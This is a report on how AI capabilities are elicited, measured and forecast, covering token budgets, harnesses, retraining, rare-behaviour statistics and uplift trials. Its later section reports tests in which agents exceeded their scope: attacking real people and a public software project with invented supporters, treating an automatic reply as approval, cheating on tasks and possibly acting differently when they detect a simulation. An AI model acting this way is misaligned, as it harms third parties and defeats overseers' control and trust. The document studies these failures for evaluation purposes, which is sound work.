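| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (programming) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
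| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics result is less solid than it looks because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points. On the medical test, by contrast, a token budget 625 times the usual size made almost no difference, so a low score does not always mean that the model has an ability more computation would bring out. McFadyen and colleagues add that another scaffold or another way of using the tokens might have helped more.

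The size of a gap also depends on the starting budget, and the small gains in programming were measured from budgets that were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two programming tests by about 25 per cent. An evaluator who used 1 million tokens would have missed that improvement, while one who used 7 million would have seen most of it.

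McFadyen and colleagues credit a model if any of its answers is correct, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests. Crediting any correct answer overstates what someone can get from the model if they cannot recognise which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was correct and 9.3 when it did not.

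AISI also measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the most advanced models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent success rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to human working time. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

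### Two scores for one model

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the number of tokens. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's model Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, whereas the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

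The higher score also cost less, at about 19,000 dollars compared with 26,000 for the lower one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A model apparently has to redo less reasoning when it keeps its earlier work.

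So a standard test can miss 37 points that users of ordinary software could obtain without retraining the model. OpenAI had found a similar gap in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retained reasoning and compaction, though this is the company's account of its own product.

The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the adapter, not from progress between models. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's score with the adapter, 99.9 per cent, to the 7.8 per cent that the older model, Sol, scored on the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which is more than the 37 points Astra gained from the adapter. The games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves, so the adapter would probably help less on a test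 made up of short questions.

### What retraining recovers

Evaluators want to know how often elicitation misses an ability that a model has. *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) tested this on models whose hidden abilities the researchers already knew. On multiple-choice questions, suitable prompts recovered the hidden performance, but steering the models' internal activity did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the most resistant models. Combining methods tended to help, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access.

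When a model fails, an evaluator who can only send prompts therefore has weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. But the researchers had made these abilities hard to find. An ability that is unused because nobody asks for it is probably easier to recover, so the failure rate of prompting here should not be taken as typical.

Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the worst case. It trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. Both still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

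Assessing marginal risk requires the comparison with other open-weight models, but that comparison could include only the training methods and competing models of 2025.

### Suppressed and absent ability

When a model doesn't show an ability, the amount of retraining it needs to show it can help distinguish whether the ability is suppressed or absent. An ability is suppressed if refusals or other training keep it out of the model's answers, and absent if the model never learned it or no longer has it.

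Developers can try to keep a model from gaining an ability by leaving relevant material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

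This is good evidence that absent knowledge is harder to obtain than suppressed knowledge. The distinction is limited, though, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A model that lacks a fact but can search the web may be as useful as one that has memorised it. "Absent" therefore describes the model without its tools, and an assessor still has to test the model with its tools. Larger models might also infer some of what the filter removed, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

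### Whether reinforcement learning reveals or creates ability

This line is harder to draw for reasoning, where there may be no particular text to leave out. Developers now improve reasoning through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some researchers think this training mainly gets a model to use abilities it already had, while others think it creates new ones. If the first group is right, every model that has not yet had this training has a large elicitation gap.

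Both camps rely on success within k attempts, usually written pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An imaginary test with two problems shows why the number of attempts (k) matters. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves problem A with probability 0.2 and problem B with probability 0.02. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0. The average score for a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 200 attempts at each problem and only one success needed, however, the original model scores about 99 per cent and the trained one 50, because the trained model can no longer solve B.

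Researchers who think the training reveals ability point to experiments in which the original model overtakes the trained one at large k. They also argue that a model learns only from attempts that happen to succeed, so it cannot learn from a problem it never solves.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that the training creates ability. Suppose a model gets each of a problem's five steps right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If training on single steps raises the probability of each to 0.7, the probability of a full solution becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The model can learn from its successes on single steps even if it has never solved the whole problem.

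They tested the idea on invented systems of algebra, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The training also made some individual problems harder, including some single steps, because it rewards the average score.

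The experiment supports the mechanism, but whether the result counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3 per cent, a limit they derive from 128 failures in a row. A model with a success rate of 0.24 per cent falls below that limit, but it has a 27 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91 per cent chance in 1,000. The original model may therefore already have had the ability for an attacker who can check exploits automatically, though a defender who gets one attempt would say that it did not.

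Much of the dispute therefore disappears once both sides state k and who checks the answers. But if the problem had 20 steps instead of five, the original success rate would be about 1 in 29 billion, and no realistic number of attempts would find a solution. It would then be more accurate to say that the training created the ability, even though it only improved steps the model could already perform.

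### How much ability may remain untapped

All these measurements cover methods that somebody has tried. People who study AI risk disagree about how much more the current models could do with methods that nobody has tried yet. The case for a large untapped margin runs in four steps:

1. Models turn out to have abilities that nobody knew about at release. Users discovered most of what GPT-3 could do after it came out.
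2. The newest models have many such abilities, because companies put far more work into building the next model than into studying the current one.
3. Safety policies that depend on a model staying below a danger line may fail, since its untapped abilities could already be past that line.
4. Assessors do not allow enough for this, because people tend to treat what they have not found as if it did not exist.

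GPT-3's history supports the claim that abilities can stay hidden, but it is weaker evidence about current models. GPT-3 had very little training after its initial stage, and researchers were only beginning to learn how to prompt such models. Even if companies study their models too little, concluding that a lot remains to be found also requires evidence about how much further study would reveal, which might be little.

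A related argument is that nobody can put an upper limit on the gap. No experiment has ruled out that a strong team could get today's best models to automate 95 per cent of the tasks in AI research, given four years and a tenth of the computation that went into training them, though most people would doubt it. Companies replace their leading models within months, and researchers move on to new kinds of task every couple of years. By contrast, thousands of researchers spent years on BERT, a language model from 2018, and learned fairly well what it could do.

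The answer is uncertain because the experiment has not been run, but that does not make a large gap likely. Spending a tenth of the original training cost would also be at least ten times the usual amount, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1 per cent. At that scale, the team may in effect be training a new model. The model's developer could pay for that, but very few attackers could.

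Sceptics of a large gap think that reinforcement learning since GPT-4 has already drawn out much of the ability that was easy to reach. For untidy tasks that models have practised less, such as running a small business, they propose a rough upper bound, which assumes that better elicitation would make a model as good at these tasks as it is at the kinds it has trained on heavily. They also estimate that spending much more computation on a model might provide the abilities expected 6 to 12 months later, but often at an impractical price.

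AISI's results allow a rough check of that last estimate. The larger budget raised the time horizon from 2 to 14 hours, which is about 2.8 doublings. Horizons on AISI's cybersecurity tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, so the increase was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60 per cent steeper, which would reduce the figure to about 8 months. The estimate of 6 to 12 months therefore looks reasonable for this kind of task. However, the larger budget was still practical, at about 10 dollars per attempt.

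The rough upper bound from well-trained tasks is useful, but it assumes that messy work requires nothing that the trained tasks don't. Critics add that computation is only one part of elicitation, and that a new method could exceed any bound based on existing ones. Before late 2024 the public had no models trained to reason at length, and few assessors had allowed for how much that training would improve performance. It is less clear that another improvement of that size could be obtained from current models.

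### Today's methods on older models

A direct test would be to apply the best current prompts, scaffolds, budgets and training to models that are 6, 12 and 18 months old. If the older models came close to today's, much of the apparent progress between generations could have been obtained earlier, and assessors should expect a similar gap between shown and obtainable performance in current models. If they stayed far behind, that gap was smaller in the older models than the improvement from building new ones.

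McFadyen and colleagues gave the same scaffold and large budgets to all six of their models, including Anthropic's Opus 4 from May 2025. The newer models still solved more tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent across the study. A 59 per cent gain would take GPT-4o only to about 2.7 steps, which suggests that a larger budget and a shared scaffold do not bring an old model up to the level of a new one.

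Sceptics and believers differ most over retraining older models with current methods, which none of these studies did. Outsiders could retrain open-weight models, but only the developers could retrain most others. Whoever did it would have to avoid training an old model on a newer one's answers, since that could transfer the newer model's abilities instead of revealing the older model's own. The newer model's score is also not a safe upper limit on what the older model could achieve, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

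### What the margin means for a pause

Some people want governments to stop companies from training more powerful models. How much such a pause would limit AI abilities depends partly on how much unused ability existing models have. If they have a lot, they could continue to become more useful through new scaffolds, more inference and further fine-tuning, none of which a rule against large initial training runs would prevent. Davidson and colleagues noted that these improvements are cheap enough for many groups to develop, which makes them harder to regulate than a training run that few companies can afford.

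A government that wanted to halt progress entirely would therefore have to restrict elicitation too, or limit the computing power available for it. This might not be necessary if it only wanted to slow progress, because less investment would slow work on elicitation as well as on training, and a smaller margin would run out sooner.

A pause would also let researchers study the same models for years, as they once did with BERT. They might find that a model already in use was past a danger threshold, and if its weights were open, it would be too late to withdraw them.

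## When unused abilities surface after release

People can discover what an existing model can do through ordinary use as well as through long research projects. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behavior that never appeared in testing can therefore appear soon after release, even if the model and its product stay the same.

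### How much a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability p each time somebody uses it. An evaluator runs n independent tests and never sees it. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, so she can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. The largest value she cannot reject is

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit of 3 per cent after 100 failed security tasks was an instance of this rule. After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03 per cent, and a behaviour just below it would still occur about 3,000 times in 10 million uses.

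A behaviour with a one in a million chance of appearing per use has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but on average it will appear 10 times in 10 million uses. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million tests in which the behaviour never appears. Whether that many tests are worth running depends on the behaviour, since ten rude replies would hardly matter but ten deleted customer databases would.

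The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that p does not change. Each of these assumptions can be false. Ten thousand rewordings of one question give much less information than ten thousand different questions, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. Customers also ask for things that no tester thought of.

One use of a model can also influence another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model may behave well at release and start behaving badly later, because its copies read the same code, memory files and web pages. One example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood is mainly worried about a more serious case, in which one copy adopts a harmful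 long-term aim and passes it on to others. It considers this quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough. But if one instance of bad behavior makes the next more likely, an average rate measured before release is a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict rare behaviour. A single refusal doesn't show how likely a model is to comply with the same request on another try, which could be one chance in a hundred or one in a billion. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. For most of their experiments, they fixed a particular harmful answer and calculated its probability from the scores the model gives each possible next token. This let them measure probabilities far too small to detect in any practical number of tries.

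Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include requests with even higher ones. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of these highest probabilities follows a power law in the number of requests.

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests produces no harmful answers, but the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, as requests become ten times rarer. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. That last request would produce a harmful answer about once in ten tries.

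In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. The total risk from n requests, each sent once, is

P(at least one occurrence) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i. No single request has to be dangerous for this to be high. If 100,000 requests each have a chance of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86 per cent.

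The researchers tested the forecasts on model-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single worst request came that close 72 per cent of the time. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they make a developer overconfident.

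A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer that has seen no failures may still find such a forecast useful. A bigger limit is that the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so extending the trend to billions of requests relies on a pattern that nobody has checked at that size. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when one fails and real customers find new uses for a model. A forecast based on plain questions would not have shown the delivery company what its model can do with a tool for running code.

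### When rare success is enough

How much a low success rate limits harm depends on whether somebody can recognise a success. If a model succeeds in 8 per cent of independent attempts and a program can check each result, 25 attempts give a chance of

1 − 0.92²⁵ ≈ 88 per cent

of at least one success. The situation reverses when a task consists of many steps and nobody checks them. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task only

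0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

of the time. So a model that is right 8 per cent of the time may be more useful to an attacker than one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Checking makes most of the difference. If the second model could check each step and retry it once after a failure, each step would succeed 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 82 per cent.

Time horizons depend on the required success rate for a similar reason. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. It will then complete 80 per cent of 19-minute tasks and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 50 seconds. Real models may not follow this pattern exactly.

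*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives a real example of rare success. Heelan, a security researcher, had found a flaw by hand in the network file-sharing code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. (The CVE number in the title refers to a second flaw, listed in a public catalogue.) To test whether OpenAI's model o3 could find the first flaw too, he gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code and asked it to look for one type of error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The model had no tools or scaffolding. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no flaw in 66, and most of the rest were false alarms.

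Heelan then repeated the experiment with about 12,000 lines of code. The model found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but among the other reports he noticed a similar flaw he had not known about. Any customer with direct access to o3 could have sent the same requests. The ability had gone unused because nobody had asked about that code.

Using o3 this way still took an expert. Heelan chose the code and the type of error to look for, and he estimated that o3 produced about one useful report for every 50 false ones. At half an hour per report, finding the useful one would take about 25 hours. One reader objected that the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was already studying, and that Heelan had discovered it himself while reading the model's output. Heelan compared the model to a fuzzer and replied that 99 per cent nonsense does not matter if some mechanism can filter it out.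 He had no automatic filter, so his result supports only the narrower claim that o3 could save time for someone able to judge its reports.

An attacker who tries ideas on a live network also risks alerting the defenders with each failure. Suppose each attempt has an 8 per cent chance of success and each failure has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker has only about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding before the first alarm. An attacker who can practise on his own copy of the software avoids this risk.

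### Whether older models could have found the same flaws

When a new model finds a serious flaw, an older model might have found it too if somebody had asked it often enough. In that case, the ability would have been available, unused, since the older model's release, even if it seemed to arrive with the new one.

Heelan ran a small test of this kind on the flaw he already knew. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Sonnet 3.7 therefore had some of the ability, though it succeeded less than half as often as o3. The result for Sonnet 3.5 is less clear, since a model with a success rate just under 3 per cent could plausibly fail all 100 runs.

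The experiment also shows how such comparisons can mislead. o3 found the same flaw in 8 runs when given 3,300 lines of code, but in only 1 when given 12,000. A researcher who gives an older model only the faulty part of a program has already done much of the searching, so the model's success does not show that it would have found the flaw on its own. A fair test would give both models the same code without hints, allow them the same number of attempts, and count false reports.

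Tests on larger tasks suggest that new models do add abilities. The company Irregular tests models on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the earlier model Sol did not identify on the same set of tasks, though most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted attack route. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, while Sol failed every time.

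This is fairly good evidence against the idea that Sol had the same ability and only needed a few more tries. The evidence would be stronger if the number of runs were stated, since even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 26 per cent. AISI, which ran the test, also said that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, but it did not measure by how much.

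### Changes that bring an ability within reach

The cases so far have involved more attempts under the same conditions. After release, the conditions usually change too, and it matters whether anyone can reverse those changes.

| Change | How it brings out an ability | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The model can run code, search the web or control other software | Yes, if the developer or customer controls the connection |
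| Larger budgets | The model can work for longer and try more often | Yes on the developer's computers, through a cap; not on anyone else's |
| More skilled users | People learn which requests, tools and checks work | Partly: the developer can close accounts and block known methods, but people keep what they have learned |
| Open weights | Anyone can remove refusals and retrain the model | No |
| Theft | The thief can do the same in secret | No |
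| Internal use before release | Staff and automated agents use the model with fewer restrictions | The use can stop, but the weights can still be stolen |

Reversing a change does not undo what happened in the meantime. If the delivery company gives its assistant a tool for running code and removes it the next day, a customer who used it to produce a working exploit still has the exploit.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why the last row belongs in the table. A developer can end the risks of customer or staff use by stopping that use. Training is harder to reverse, because a finished model can be stolen even if nobody is using it. METR also worries about employees misusing a model in secret, and in January 2025 it recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

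Withdrawing a hosted model is also less effective once others have published a similar one. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the current gap holds, a developer that discovers a dangerous cybersecurity ability and removes it from its own product gains perhaps half a year before people can get it elsewhere.

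A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can try to leave an ability out by filtering the training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. AISI's October 2026 results for open-weight protein models were less encouraging. AISI found that filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that fine-tuning might bring it back. The two results do not contradict each other, because protein models differ from the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They suggest that a developer should test whether retraining restores the ability in its own model before relying on the filter.

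### Actions that nobody asked for

In all of these cases, a person works to obtain the ability. An assessor may still assume that a model will not use a dangerous ability on its own initiative. AISI's 2026 tests provide some of the best evidence on this because they counted how often that assumption was wrong.

In July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused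 the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The figures for individual models are more informative than the total. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and acted outside the test in 9 of them, or 21 per cent. Sol did so in 1 of 35, or about 3 per cent. The other five models never did so in 44 runs, but by the rule for clean tests their true rate could still be as high as almost 7 per cent. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. A single unusual run may therefore have made agents in other runs more likely to act outside the test.

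AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet.

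AISI followed this test with simulations in which no real system was at risk, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed such attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its own judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

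Less serious violations are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in 7.8 per cent. These rates can't be compared directly with the 29.2 per cent, because they cover different tasks and much milder acts.

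### Why the rates differ so much

Later experiments with Mythos 5 produced a far higher rate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record of the July incident, and it began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The 83 per cent applies only to runs that had reached that point, and most of the original runs never did.

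The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a related experiment by AISI. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit did not lower the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. This result weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about its target. The experiment does not establish what the model would have done without a security task to complete.

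Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's simulations, but OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data, in realistic browsing and office settings.

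AISI and OpenAI may both be right. Astra could be more careful than Sol in ordinary browsing and office work, but more willing to break the rules when it sees no other way to complete a difficult security task. A developer that quoted only its own result, or a critic who quoted only AISI's, would give a wrong impression of the model's overall behavior.

### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

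To get from a test to ordinary use, an assessor needs to know how often the conditions of the test occur there. In a simple form,

rate in ordinary use = Σ (share of uses in situation s) × (rate of the action in situation s),

where the sum covers all the situations in which people use the model. AISI measured the second factor for a few extreme situations. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 sessions resembles its July test and that a model acts outside its task in 20 per cent of them. These situations alone would then produce 20 such actions per million sessions. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and AISI's tests were not designed to provide the real figure. On the delivery company's website it is zero, because customers cannot give the assistant a security task and it has no tools.

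Working safeguards lower the rate further. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block what Astra did in the simulations. AISI says developers may also need isolation and monitoring, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. It also warns that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model that detects a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because somebody may be watching.

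Some direct evidence comes from outside AISI. In four incidents during an outside partner's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models reached real systems after a mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had selected for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This suggests that such events are rare in those records, but the conclusion depends on how reliably Claude recognises them. In all four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a released model would treat targets it knew to be real.

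AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that there is no clear sign of it outside testing. Its results apply more directly to internal research, where staff may give a powerful agent a hard task, internet access and fewer filters. The conditions in July were roughly the same, and AISI now warns that harm may arise in such settings as well as from misuse by the public.

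Records of actual use could supply the missing share. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live requests, which would show how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour and how much longer it can run at low risk. Tracking would also detect gradual changes in what people ask for, which a test before release can't do. But it requires access to the requests and the model's scores, so developers could do it only for models they run.

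## Whether an ability that surfaces changes anything in the world

A working exploit is far more useful to a gang that can already carry out the rest of a theft than to a novice who can't. To estimate how much harm an ability adds, an assessor therefore needs to model the whole crime as well as score the AI.

### From ability to expected harm

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted methods that industries such as nuclear power use to estimate the risk of accidents. For deliberate misuse, they multiply four quantities:

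expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × harm per success.

They then split the attack into the steps it requires and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. If every step is necessary, the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of these estimates.

Imagine that 20 gangs each attack hospitals 10 times a year, and that an attack has four steps with a 50 per cent chance each. A new model then raises the chance of one step, writing the exploit, to 75 per cent:

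without the model: 200 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5 successful attacks a year
with the model: 200 × 0.5³ × 0.75 = 18.75.

Now suppose one of the other steps, such as moving through the hospital's network unnoticed, succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. The expected number of successes rises from 0.25 to 0.375 a year. The relative uplift is the same, a factor of 1.5, but the absolute effect is 50 times smaller. The model adds about six successful attacks a year in the first case and one every eight years in the second.

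The effect stays small only while the bottleneck remains. If another tool later raised the 1 per cent step to 50 per cent, the unchanged model's exploit-writing ability would add 6.25 attacks a year instead of 0.125.

The calculation also assumes that every gang uses the model. If only 1 attempt in 10 involves it, the model adds 0.625 attacks a year in the first case. People who use the same formula can disagree about this share. Someone who judges a model by its conduct in use would enter today's share, while someone who counts obtainable ability would ask how high the share could go.

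### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI from past incidents and other statistics. They then ask specialists how each quantity in that estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. The specialists make their estimates alone, discuss them and revise them. A computer simulation combines the revised estimates, including the ranges the specialists consider plausible.

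Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, expected losses were higher with the best models of about October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. None of the four quantities explained most of the change across the nine kinds of attack, so a test of whether attacks succeed would miss part of the effect, such as more people attempting them.

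Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. One reason was that AI tools might hinder attackers who were already skilled. The fall may also be partly an artefact, because language models role-playing security specialists made these estimates, and the models often gave narrower ranges than the original ones.

The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their caution seems right, because human specialists estimated only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and they sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated specialists did.

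These risk models use test scores as inputs, so if weak elicitation or sandbagging makes a score too low, the risk estimate will be too low in every scenario that uses that score. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an error, if they included it, would matter more than any other quantity in the model.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

For some steps, an experiment can replace the specialists' guesses. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some people access to a model and compare their results with those of people without it.

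Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet without AI, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone worked alone on tasks that represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

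The main measure was completion of three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) without it. Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant, though 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group.

The AI group did get further. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so some might have finished with more time. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and some harm.

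### What a null result on a rare outcome can show

The AI group had four successes and the other group had five, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95 per cent interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time.

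The trial is more informative about the absolute effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The trial can't exclude an increase by that factor of 2.25, but its counts make an increase of more than about 7 percentage points unlikely, and the forecast was 15. So the forecasters were probably wrong about how many more novices would succeed, though they may have been right about the ratio.

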